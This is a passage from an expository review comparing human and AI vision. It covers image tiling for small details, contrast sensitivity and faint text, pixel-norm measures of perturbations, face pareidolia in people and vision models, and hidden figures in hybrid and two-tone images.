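| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The two OpenAI models scored low on whole photographs for a different reason. OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photographs as too large, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the accepted photographs.

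Shrinking doesn't account for all of the improvement. Claude received the photograph at full size for about half of the questions, and on those tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. Tiles also help with some objects that aren't tiny. The typical target in the V\* questions was 36 pixels across its shorter side, about three times the height of the smallest text Sonnet could read on the largest background, and tiles still helped the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 points.

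A model that can't see a detail may still give a confident answer about it. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that Claude and Gemini each got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. For about half of these, both models chose the option that the picture didn't show enough detail. Most of Claude's other answers had low stated confidence, and only 5% to 9% of all its answers to these questions were confident mistakes, compared with 43% to 48% for Gemini. When tiles were sent only after an unsure answer, Claude's accuracy was within 1.4 points of its accuracy when they were always sent. Gemini's was 2.7 to 3.7 points lower, because it gave fewer signs that it had missed something.

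## Faint patterns and human contrast vision

A pattern can be large enough to see but too faint. The cat drawing is still easy to see at 10% opacity. How much further it could fade and remain visible depends on its size, how finely its brightness varies and what lies behind it.

Vision scientists usually measure contrast with Michelson's formula,

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + L_{\min}},$$

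where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the amounts of light coming from the brightest and darkest parts of a pattern. The result runs from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%. Pixel norms measure stored values instead, and on a typical screen the light rises roughly as the stored value to the power 2.2. Black strokes at 10% opacity on white therefore have a contrast of about 12%.

### The contrast sensitivity function

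The standard test pattern is a grating, a set of blurred light and dark stripes. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968), Campbell and Robson tested themselves, adjusting each grating's contrast until they could barely detect it. That contrast is the threshold, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. The contrast sensitivity function gives sensitivity at each spatial frequency, measured in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle. A degree spans about 7 millimetres at a distance of 40 centimetres.

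Contrast sensitivity is highest for stripes of intermediate width and falls for finer or broader ones. For a grating two degrees wide, Campbell and Robson found the peak at 4 cycles per degree. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual peak between 2 and 4. Fine stripes are harder to see because the eye's optics blur them. Broad patterns are harder to see because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit each other. This lower sensitivity to broad patterns helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting, and it lets makers of some optical illusions hide broad, faint shapes.

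Near peak sensitivity, human contrast thresholds can be below 1%. In good conditions, people can see patterns fainter than an ordinary image file can store, since one step between the usual 256 brightness levels is a contrast of about 0.9% at mid-grey. Because these steps are often larger than human thresholds, Cai and colleagues had to give their models images with decimal brightness values.

Human sensitivity to contrast varies greatly with the pattern and the viewer. It is lower for small or dim patterns, for patterns away from the centre of gaze, and in older people. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one formula for predicting this sensitivity. The formula's typical error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5, so a threshold predicted for an average viewer is only approximate.

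The pixel norm that predicts whether people can see a target depends on the target's size. *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* describes two laws for how the contrast threshold falls as a target grows. For small targets, contrast multiplied by area is constant at threshold (Ricco's law). For larger ones, contrast multiplied by the square root of area is constant (Piper's law). If a target changes $k$ pixels by $a$ each on a uniform background, people detect it at a fixed value of $ak$, its L1 norm, under Ricco's law, and at a fixed value of $a\sqrt{k}$, its L2 norm, under Piper's law. Beyond a certain size, extra area stops helping and only $a$, the L-infinity norm, matters. No single norm predicts visibility at all sizes, and none accounts for spatial frequency.

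### Detecting a pattern and recognising it

People only have to tell a pattern from a blank field to detect a grating, but, as *The visual filter mediating letter identification* points out, they have to assign a letter to one of many learned categories to recognise it. Recognition can need far more contrast than detection.

Campbell and Robson measured how much contrast they needed to tell a grating with smoothly varying stripes from one with sharp-edged stripes. At 8 cycles per degree, they needed about 40 times the contrast required to detect any stripes. At 1.4 cycles per degree, they could tell the two apart at almost the lowest contrast at which they could see stripes.

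This happens because a sharp-edged grating is a sum of smooth ones. The first has the same frequency as the stripes, and the next has three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude. People can't see that the edges are sharp until this second component reaches its threshold. For stripes at 8 cycles per degree, the second component is at 24, where sensitivity is about 13 times lower. The component therefore needs about 13 times the contrast but has only a third of the amplitude, which gives the factor of 40. For stripes at 1.4 cycles per degree, the second component is at 4.2, near the peak of sensitivity.

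The same principle applies to a faint drawing. Someone might see a smudge on the page even when the contrast is too low to show the fine lines that identify the drawing as a cat.

*Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision* (Legge, Rubin and Luebker, 1987) measured how faint text can be and still be read. Lines of text drifted across a bright screen in a dark room, and people read them aloud at increasing speeds until they made mistakes. The table gives approximate results for two readers, with letter size measured from the centre of one letter to the centre of the next.

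| Letter size | Words per minute at 96% contrast | Words per minute at 10% contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 degrees | 300 | 75 for one reader, 0 for the other |
| 1 degree | 300 | 200 |
| 12 degrees | 150 | 50 |

With letters one degree wide, a little more than twice the size of newsprint, both readers still read about 30 words per minute at 2% contrast, which Legge and colleagues treat as roughly the threshold for reading. The threshold for naming single letters was about a quarter of that, or 0.5%. Whether the text was black on white or white on black made no consistent difference.

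Researchers disagree about whether detection and recognition are separate steps in the brain. BPS Research Digest's *Seeing what things are* (2005) describes an experiment by Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher in which people categorised objects in briefly shown pictures as quickly as they detected them. The Temporal Dynamics Learning Center's *Knowing An Object Is There Does Not Necessarily Mean You Know What It Is* describes later work by Michael Mack and colleagues that separated the two. Turning objects upside down made them harder to categorise but had no significant effect on detection, and degrading the pictures hurt categorisation more than detection. The two results are compatible if detection and recognition take about the same time for clear, upright pictures but not for degraded ones, which faint patterns more closely resemble.

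### Which frequencies carry identity

Letters remain readable when most of their spatial frequencies are missing. Legge and colleagues report from earlier work that people can read quickly using a band one octave wide, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. The most useful band, from one to two cycles per letter, shows the main strokes but not the sharpness of their edges. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, cite studies in which people named 80% of letters correctly even when blur had removed everything above 0.9 cycles per letter. As the title indicates, such letters need more contrast.

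Photographed objects vary much more than letters, so one might expect people to use a wider range of frequencies to recognise them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested this by making 1,100 photographs grey, reducing their contrast to 20% of the original and adding noise. The noise came in seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, and at four strengths. Fourteen people and 76 neural networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The people had unlimited time.

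Subramanian and colleagues found how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the viewer must depend on that band. The researchers then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and measured the curve's width at half its height.

The human curve was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as for letters and gratings, and was centred at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' curves ranged in width from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained network. People therefore relied on a twofold range of frequencies, while the networks relied on ranges from about fivefold to sixtyfold. Noise that was too coarse or too fine to bother people could still make a network fail. Because the noise bands were an octave wide, the experiment could not show whether the human band is even narrower.

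The study found that adversarial training made networks' sensitivity to noise less like people's. Ten of the networks had the same design and differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their adversarial training. Those that withstood attacks better had wider bands and were more sensitive to noise at their most sensitive frequency. Together with the band's centre, these two properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack among adversarially trained networks.

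Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. In favor of this idea, people have the narrowest band, and networks with narrower bands relied more on shape. But among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider bands. The experiment shows that adversarial training widens the band, but it doesn't show whether the width itself affects robustness.

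### People and networks at low contrast

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) became a standard comparison of people and networks on degraded photographs. It includes 82,880 human trials covering twelve kinds of degradation, including blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. In the contrast experiment, the photographs ranged from 100% contrast down to 1%.

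In 2018, people did better than three well-known networks on degraded images, but their lead was small at low contrast and larger for blur and added noise. Low contrast was therefore already one of the easier problems for networks. Training a network on one kind of degradation made it better than people at that kind, but often did not help it with others. Even networks trained on a broad mix of degradations scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of their training, when guessing would give about 6%.

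Cai and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos's group, which found that the gap between people and networks in coping with distortions was shrinking. But networks that score about as well as people may still see differently. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases…*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the 2018 trials to see which objects people and networks mistook for which. People made slightly lopsided errors across many pairs of categories, for instance calling one animal by another's name a little more often than the reverse. Networks had fewer lopsided pairs, but the imbalance in those pairs was over three times as large, because networks tended to give the same few answers when unsure. Fifteen newer designs, including vision transformers, also made more lopsided errors than people overall.

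These experiments used photographs of objects, which remain fairly rich even at reduced contrast. Cai and colleagues instead tested 45 models with the simple patterns that vision scientists use, comparing each model's internal response to a faint pattern with its response to a blank field. No model followed the human contrast sensitivity function. Many were less sensitive at low frequencies, as people are, but they tended to respond weakly to low contrast and irregularly across frequencies. Because models and human eyes have different limits, a model can read some faint text that its user misses.

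### One word at three opacities

Suppose the word CAT is overlaid in white capitals on a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The letters are 60 pixels apart, and their strokes cover 2,000 pixels, as many as the cat drawing. On a typical monitor with 60 pixels per degree, each letter is about one degree wide. If the photograph behind the word is an even mid-grey, an opacity of $\alpha$ changes each stroke pixel by $0.5\alpha$.

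| Opacity | L-infinity | L2 | Contrast on screen | Prediction from reading thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 4.5 | 20% | Easy to read |
| 5% | 0.025 | 1.1 | 5% | Readable, but more slowly |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.22 | 1% | Single letters at best |

This word's 1% contrast is half the threshold for reading but twice the threshold for naming a single letter. An image file with 256 brightness levels would store the word as a difference of one level, and rounding would erase it below about 0.4% opacity.

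The predictions assume practised viewers with good eyesight, a bright screen in a dark room, and close attention to the place where the word appears. Daylight reflected from the screen would lower the contrast. On the letter chart described in *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity*, people with a normal score can read letters at 1% contrast, while people whose score indicates visual impairment need about 3% or more. Someone with such an impairment would probably miss the faintest word.

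Robust training for ImageNet usually limits perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 4/255, which allows this word an opacity of up to about 3%. Its contrast would then be 3.4%, above the reading threshold, so a perturbation within that limit can be a readable word on a smooth grey surface.

A photograph is rarely so smooth, and its texture can hide the word. This effect is called masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see, especially if the two have similar spatial frequencies and orientations. According to Legge and colleagues, the smallest increase in a pattern's contrast that people can detect typically grows as the existing contrast to the power 0.6. If the same rule held for letters on a texture, foliage with 20% contrast at the letters' frequencies would raise the 0.5% threshold for a single letter to about $0.5 \times (20/0.5)^{0.6} \approx 4.6\%$. The word at 1% would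 be invisible, the one at 5% would be barely recognisable, and the one at 20% would remain legible. This is a rough estimate, since the rule comes from gratings rather than words on photographs.

### Noise of the same size

Whether noise of the same size hides the word depends on the noise's frequencies. The frequency band most useful for reading the letters is one to two cycles per letter, or about 4 to 7 cycles across the picture. Random noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel spreads its power evenly over all the frequencies the image can hold, so only about 0.26% of that power falls in the band.

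Noise with the same L2 norm as the 5% word would change each pixel by only about 0.005, and almost none of its power would interfere with the letters. Noise with the same L-infinity norm could change every pixel by 0.025. Its L2 norm would then be five times as large as the word's, but its power in the letters' band would still be only about 7% of the word's total power. Either noise would add some grain but probably leave the word readable.

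Noise filtered to lie entirely in the letters' band would have about 380 times as much power there for the same L2 norm. It would look like soft blotches about as wide as the letters' strokes and gaps, and it could make the 5% word unreadable. It might not hide a word at 20% opacity, even if the noise were proportionally stronger, because people can use other frequencies when the contrast is high enough, as they do with blurred letters.

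The same blotches would obscure the rest of the photograph less. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, people recognised objects mainly from frequencies several times higher than the letters' band, so a truck or a bear could still be easy to recognise through noise that hid the word.

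## Faces seen in objects and in noise

Pareidolia means seeing a meaningful pattern, most often a face, where nobody put one. Many people see a startled face in a plug socket with two upright slots above a round hole. Dai and Gifford mention faces seen in toast. Psychologists have gone further and shown people images of pure noise to find out how small the cues for a face can be.

### Faces and letters in pure noise

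Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, told participants that half of the images they would see contained a face. In a separate session they said the same about letters. Every image was pure noise, but people reported faces in 34% of them and letters in 38%. fMRI showed that the right fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to most other objects, responded distinctively when people reported faces but not when they reported letters.

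To learn what prompted the answers, researchers average all the images in which someone reported a face and subtract the average of the others. The result, called a classification image, shows where the noise tended to be darker or lighter when the answer was yes. Liu and colleagues' classification images looked like a face in the face session and like a letter in the letter session. Face-specific activity in the right fusiform face area was stronger when the classification image looked more like a face.

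Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, had used this method to reconstruct the letter that observers had in mind. A few observers spent many sessions looking for an S in white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, and firmly believed that they saw it. The picture reconstructed from their answers showed an S. In a second experiment, observers looked for a smile inside the outline of a face.

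*A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* simulates the letter experiment with grids of 50 by 50 pixels, each black or white at random. Suppose that an observer's imagined S covers 300 of these 2,500 pixels, and that the observer answers yes whenever more than half of the 300 are black. On average, about 157 of them are black in a "yes" image and 143 in a "no" image. Turning seven of those 157 black pixels white would therefore change a typical yes into a no.

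Because the difference is so small, it takes a great many images to reveal the S. The correlation between the answer and any one of the 300 pixels is about $0.8/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.046$. Chance alone produces correlations of around $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ images, or about 0.046 after 480 images and 0.007 after 20,000. Real observers are less consistent than this one, so they need even more images.

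In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) pooled the answers of 699 students, who judged the same 480 images across three experiments. The images consisted of dark blobs of three sizes in random positions. When students looked for letters, the classification image had dark patches near the centre. When they looked for faces, the patches were scattered with no obvious structure, perhaps because people saw faces in different parts of the images. When Rieth and colleagues added an oval about the size of a face to every image, the patches roughly formed eyes, a nose and a mouth.

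### Perception or suggestion

A classification image shows that people's answers depended on the noise, but not that they saw a face. Someone who sees only blobs, but believes that half of the images contain a face, could pick the images whose blobs look most like a face and produce the same classification image.

Rieth and colleagues encouraged students to report faces in noise by telling them to report a face about half the time and warning them that they might feel they were guessing. Practice began with a mix of images that contained faces and images of pure noise. In the first face experiment, students included in the final analysis reported a face in 5% or 6% of the noise images during this stage. Once the real faces stopped appearing, they reported faces in 29% of the images, and later in 39%. The noise was of the same kind throughout, so the increase must have come mainly from what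 the students expected. Afterwards, however, the vast majority said they were convinced that some of the later images had contained a face or letter.

Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019) only partly replicated the brain findings with nine people in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*. Four people had strong activity in the brain's face areas when they reported a face, and the other five had none, even by a lenient statistical standard. Participants reported faces in 9% to 44% of the images, but this variation did not explain the difference in brain activity. Months later, the researchers reached three of the five people without the activity. Two said they had never seen a face and had pressed the button because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

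Nine people is a small sample, but those two confessions show that people sometimes report faces they haven't seen. Brain activity doesn't fully settle whether someone saw a face, because the fusiform face area is also active when people imagine faces, as Rieth and colleagues note. The noise experiments are good evidence of which patterns people look for, but weaker evidence of how often people see them. They also don't show that faces are special, since Liu and colleagues' participants reported letters at least as often.

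### Objects that look like faces for a moment

People see faces in objects such as sockets without being told to look for them. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) paired each of 32 photographs of face-like objects with a similar photograph of the same kind of object that doesn't look like a face, and added 32 human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 10.0 for human faces, 6.3 for the face-like objects and 0.7 for the ordinary ones.

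Wardle and colleagues recorded other participants' brain activity as they viewed the pictures, using fMRI for 16 people and MEG for 22. Participants only had to say whether each picture tilted left or right, so the instructions gave them no reason to look for faces. The researchers then trained a program to tell from the brain activity which kind of picture someone was looking at, and tested it on pictures left out of the training.

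With fMRI, the program could tell face-like objects from ordinary ones using activity in two face areas, though the effect was modest. It could not do so using areas that specialise in objects or scenes. With MEG, it was best at telling the two apart about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when its ability to tell human faces from objects also first peaked. It had a second peak for human faces at about 260 milliseconds, but none for face-like objects. By then, the brain activity for face-like objects was much closer to the activity for ordinary objects.

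Wardle and colleagues conclude that the brain has a fast face detector that accepts rough matches, and that the brain corrects the detector's mistakes within a quarter of a second. The early peak is good evidence against the idea that people first recognise the object and then reinterpret its parts as eyes and a mouth. But "corrects" may be too strong, because the program could still distinguish the two kinds of object for most of the following second, though much less accurately, and people keep seeing the face for as long as they look.

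It is also uncertain whether the early response depends on how the features are arranged. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* describes recordings from eight macaques that viewed 100 face-like objects and 100 matched controls. The experimenters also cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which keeps most of the features intact but stops people from seeing a face. Cells that prefer faces responded more to the parts than to their layout. If human cells behave the same way, round, eye-like parts could produce some of the early response by themselves.

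### Covering one eye of a socket

A small change can remove the face seen in an electrical socket. Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels shows a socket whose plate has a brightness of 0.9. The two slots are each 8 pixels wide and 24 high, the round hole below them is 20 pixels across, and all three have a brightness of 0.1. Covering one slot with a sticker that matches the plate changes 192 pixels by 0.8 each.

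| Change to the socket | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Likely effect on the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover one slot | 192 | 154 | 11.1 | 0.8 | Gone or much weaker |
| Cover both slots and the hole | 698 | 558 | 21.1 | 0.8 | Gone |
| Slide everything 25 pixels sideways | 1,396 | 1,117 | 29.9 | 0.8 | Unchanged |
| Turn everything upside down | 1,396 | 1,117 | 29.9 | 0.8 | Much weaker |

The sticker alters 0.4% of the image and leaves a slot and a hole, though someone who had already noticed the face might now see a wink. The last column is a prediction, since none of these experiments covered single features. The entry for turning the socket upside down has the best support. Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, report that inverting a face-like picture severely impairs the impression of a face, although the picture contains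 the same information. In this example, sliding the features sideways changes the image by exactly as much as inverting them, under all four norms, but leaves the face as it was.

People can still recognise the socket when the slot is covered. The face is a second meaning of the picture, and it depends on fewer marks than the first. Erasing the lines of the cat drawing, by contrast, leaves nothing to recognise.

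### Training a detector to see false faces

In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) asked whether a machine that is good at finding real faces also finds false ones. They searched a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed pictures of actual people and animals. One annotator boxed and described each face in the remaining 5,000 images, and the researchers checked the results. The annotator judged 47% of the faces to be accidental rather than designed. About as many looked like animals as like humans.

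Their detector, RetinaFace, had been trained on 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 human faces. They measured its performance by average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds every marked face and ranks all of them above any false detection. They then trained copies of the detector further on different kinds of face. The table shows the results for two versions of RetinaFace, built on the MobileNet and ResNet50 networks.

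| Further training | Average precision, MobileNet | Average precision, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Pareidolic faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and pareidolic faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces helped far more than training on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs of people. Hamilton and colleagues say that it closed around half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on pareidolic faces. That is true of ResNet50, which gained 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but not of MobileNet, which gained 6.9 of 24.1, or 29%.

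One proposed explanation is that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors had to notice animals' faces as well as human ones. The experiment, which nobody could carry out on people, supports a more general conclusion, that a detector trained to accept faces as varied in shape and colour as animals' will accept other things too. Training on cartoons or masks might have had the same effect. Even the detectors trained on pareidolic faces missed many of the annotated ones, although some of those misses may reflect one annotator's judgement, since people don't all see the same faces.

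### Why some textures are full of faces

Clouds and wood grain often seem to contain faces, while clear sky and fine sand rarely do. Hamilton and colleagues propose two mathematical models of the difference. The first describes a random image as a sum of fixed patterns, some coarse and some fine, each with a random strength. The strength of pattern $i$ varies around zero with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A face needs that pattern at strength $a_i$, and $\gamma_i$ describes how far the strength can stray before the image stops looking like the face. With $s_i^2$ short for the sum of $\sigma_i^2$ and $\gamma_i^2$, the likelihood of a match is

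$$\frac{1}{s_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{a_i^2}{2s_i^2}\right).$$

For a given face, this likelihood is highest when $s_i$ equals the size of $a_i$. If the random image varies too little in some pattern, that pattern is rarely as strong as the face needs, and if it varies too much, the pattern is usually too strong. The likelihood of a complete face is the product of these likelihoods over all the patterns. Faces have most of their contrast in coarse patterns but also need some fine detail. Very smooth images lack that detail, while images full of fine texture have too much of it, and the excess has to cancel out by chance.

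The second model deals with features. A face has four regions, which must contain a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth. Features of each type appear at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per region. A region fits if it contains exactly one feature of the right type, which has probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and none of the other three types, which has probability $e^{-3\lambda}$. Multiplying these over four regions gives

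$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}.$$

The probability peaks at about 1 in 14,000 when $\lambda = 1/4$, where a region contains an average of one feature, counting all types. At $\lambda = 1$ it is about 1 in 9 million, because nearly every region contains an extra feature. A face could appear in many places in an image, so the chance of finding one somewhere is higher than these figures. The model's criterion is also stricter than people's, since a single missing or extra feature always destroys the face.

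Both models predict that people will see the most faces in images of medium complexity. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people noise images with nine levels of detail and asked how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. The average count was highest when most of the detail above about 16 cycles per image was filtered out, and each person's peak was at or near that level. People still spent time searching the finest noise, so they hadn't just given up on it. Two more people saw the images at half the size and produced a similar curve, which suggests that the limits of eyesight are not the only cause. The trained detectors also found the most faces in noise of medium complexity.

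The peak is convincing, but it is a weak test of the formulas. Very smooth noise has no features and very fine noise looks like even grain, so almost any theory of face detection would predict a peak somewhere in between. The task also told people to count faces, so it shares some of the earlier noise experiments' problem with suggestion. Suggestion could raise the counts at every level of smoothness, but it doesn't easily explain why they were highest in the middle.

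### Models that answer "human" when the face is gone

A vision model might call a face-like object "human" without using the face. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested this on Hamilton and colleagues' images. They cropped each picture to the face and asked six models to label it as a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or as "other". They also asked this about three inputs with no face-like arrangement: the same crop cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, a plain patch of the crop's average colour, and a piece of background from the same photograph.

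The table gives the percentage of "human" answers for 400 crops with faces annotated as non-human. The last column is for photographs of real people.

| Model | Face-like crop | Shuffled | Average colour | Background | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
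| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 50.5 | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | not tested |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labeled about the same share of face-like crops human, but only LLaVA-1.5 did so because of the face. Qwen2-VL also labeled every blank patch human. It described a person in all 20 of the blank patches that Chen and colleagues asked it to describe, and its answer was still "human" when they sent no image. SmolVLM rarely labeled a crop human, but nearly all the crops it did label human had a face-like pattern.

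The two CLIP models gave the answer most often when the tiles were shuffled. CLIP compares an image with a short text for each label and picks the closest match, even if it is poor. Shuffled tiles don't resemble "none of the above", so CLIP picks one of the face labels. Chen and colleagues then gave each label four texts, including concrete descriptions of non-faces, such as a texture or a household object. With these texts, the smaller CLIP model called 36.2% of the intact crops human, 22.0% of the shuffled ones and none of the blank patches.

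The wording of the question could also remove a model's sensitivity to the face. When the question said that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96% of the intact crops and for nearly everything else. Rieth and colleagues' students likewise reported many more faces once they expected them. But their answers still depended on the noise, whereas LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" slightly more often when there was no face.

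Chen and colleagues also say that models interpret these faces differently from people, who see many of them as animals or cartoons. The labels for this comparison came mostly from Hamilton and colleagues' single annotator, so it is less reliable than the comparison between intact and shuffled crops, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a face resembles. The three models that answer in text have only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

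### Why a visual system might accept false faces

The usual explanation is that missing a real face costs more than seeing a false one. Suppose that a missed face costs $m$, a false alarm costs $f$, and the evidence gives a probability $p$ that a face is present. Ignoring a possible face has an expected cost of $pm$, and reacting to it has an expected cost of $(1-p)f$. Reacting is therefore better whenever

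$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}.$$

If missing a face does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best policy is to react to anything with more than a 1% chance of being a face, even though nearly all reactions to doubtful cases would then be mistakes.

*Face pareidolia and its neural mechanism* (2018) argues that the benefit of finding faces quickly far outweighs the harm of seeing false ones. It points out that ten-month-old infants and other primates also respond to face-like objects, so pareidolia doesn't depend on culture or language. Wardle and colleagues' timing results fit this argument, since a false face does very little harm if the brain mostly corrects the mistake within a quarter of a second.

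None of this measures how much harm the mistakes do, though, and a detector can produce false faces without evolutionary pressure. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Dobs, in which a neural network trained to identify faces and sort objects relied on face-like features when it mistook objects for faces. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people found letters in noise as readily as faces, even though writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped a letter detector. Expectation and long practice with a kind of pattern may be enough to make people see it where it isn't. The evolutionary account is still plausible for the fast response to objects, where nobody has told people what to expect, but the evidence for it is mostly that it is consistent with the findings.

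## Letters and figures hidden in optical illusions

Some pictures show one thing up close and another from across a room. Others look like an ordinary street or forest until the viewer squints, and then the shadows spell a word. In both kinds, fine detail shows one thing and broad areas of light and dark show the other. People can switch between the two by squinting or changing their distance, but vision-language models usually report the scene and miss the word.

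### Hybrid images

In 2006 Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns described hybrid images, which combine the coarse part of one picture with the fine detail of another. If $A$ and $B$ are the two pictures and $G$ is a blurring filter, the hybrid is

$$H = G(A) + \big(B - G(B)\big).$$

The first term keeps the low spatial frequencies of $A$, and the bracket keeps the high frequencies of $B$. Blurring removes those high frequencies, so blurring the hybrid leaves mostly $A$.

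Stepping back has a similar effect. *BAIT* (2026) explains that moving away from a picture of fixed size raises the spatial frequency of everything in it, as measured at the eye, so people need more contrast to see its details. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made hybrids 448 pixels wide and put the cutoff at 15% of the highest frequency, or about 34 cycles per image. If such a hybrid is 12 centimetres wide on a screen 40 centimetres away, the fine picture runs from the cutoff at 2 cycles per degree up to 13, a range people see well. From 4 metres away, the fine picture starts at about 20 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is poor. A coarse shape with 5 cycles across the image moves from 0.3 to 3 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity.

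Gavrikov and colleagues tested whether people and models favor the coarse or the fine object in hybrid images. Each of the 1,680 hybrids combined two objects, such as a cat and a clock, and viewers chose one label from a list of 16. When people named either object, they chose the coarse one 79.5% of the time. None of the 15 vision-language models chose it more than 61% of the time, and the two Gemma models chose the fine one more often.

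The human result probably depends on the viewing conditions. People took part online, and Gavrikov and colleagues note that a preference for low frequencies typically means the picture was small or far away. The same people might have named the object shown in fine detail more often on a large screen.

### Two-tone pictures

Mooney images, named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, are blurred photographs in which every pixel above a chosen brightness has been turned white and every other pixel black. Many look like random patches at first, but once a viewer recognises the face or animal, it is hard to stop seeing it. The image doesn't change when this happens, so no norm on pixel changes can measure what the viewer gained.

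Turning a photograph into the black-and-white picture is a large change by comparison. If the brightness values of a 224 by 224 photograph are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding each one to black or white gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 65. Erasing the solid cat drawing takes a perturbation with a norm of 44.7.

In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) tested whether people and two older neural networks could identify ten celebrities in such pictures. The researchers also reversed the contrast, swapping dark and light, which makes shadows hard to interpret.

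| Faces shown | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, contrast reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, contrast reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

Blur alone hardly affected people or networks, so the networks began to struggle only when the greys were removed or the contrast was reversed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reversal harms networks disproportionately. The blurred faces clearly support this, since reversal lowered the networks' scores by 72 percentage points and people's by 27. For the two-tone faces, people's scores fell by slightly more points than the networks' scores, which were already lower before the reversal.

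The networks in this test, AlexNet and VGG19, date from 2012 and 2014, and newer models do much better on two-tone animals. *GestaltBench* turned animal photographs into sparse black and white patches, and all 11 models named more than half of the animals. These two-tone images were one of four image types, out of 12, on which the best model beat people. Six models scored higher on the patches than on the photographs. *GestaltBench* suggests that removing the texture made the shapes easier to isolate. Selection may also have helped, because the two-tone set contained only the 306 pictures that passed a check for quality and recognisability, while the photograph set contained all 800 originals.

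### Scenes whose shadows spell a word

Image generators can hide a pattern without an obvious overlay. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description, such as a city street at sunset. An added network called ControlNet takes a second picture, for example black letters on white, and steers each step towards the same arrangement of light and dark. The generator fills the dark areas with things that belong in the scene, such as trees or doorways. In one *GestaltBench* picture, white ornaments on a park bench spell "Faith".

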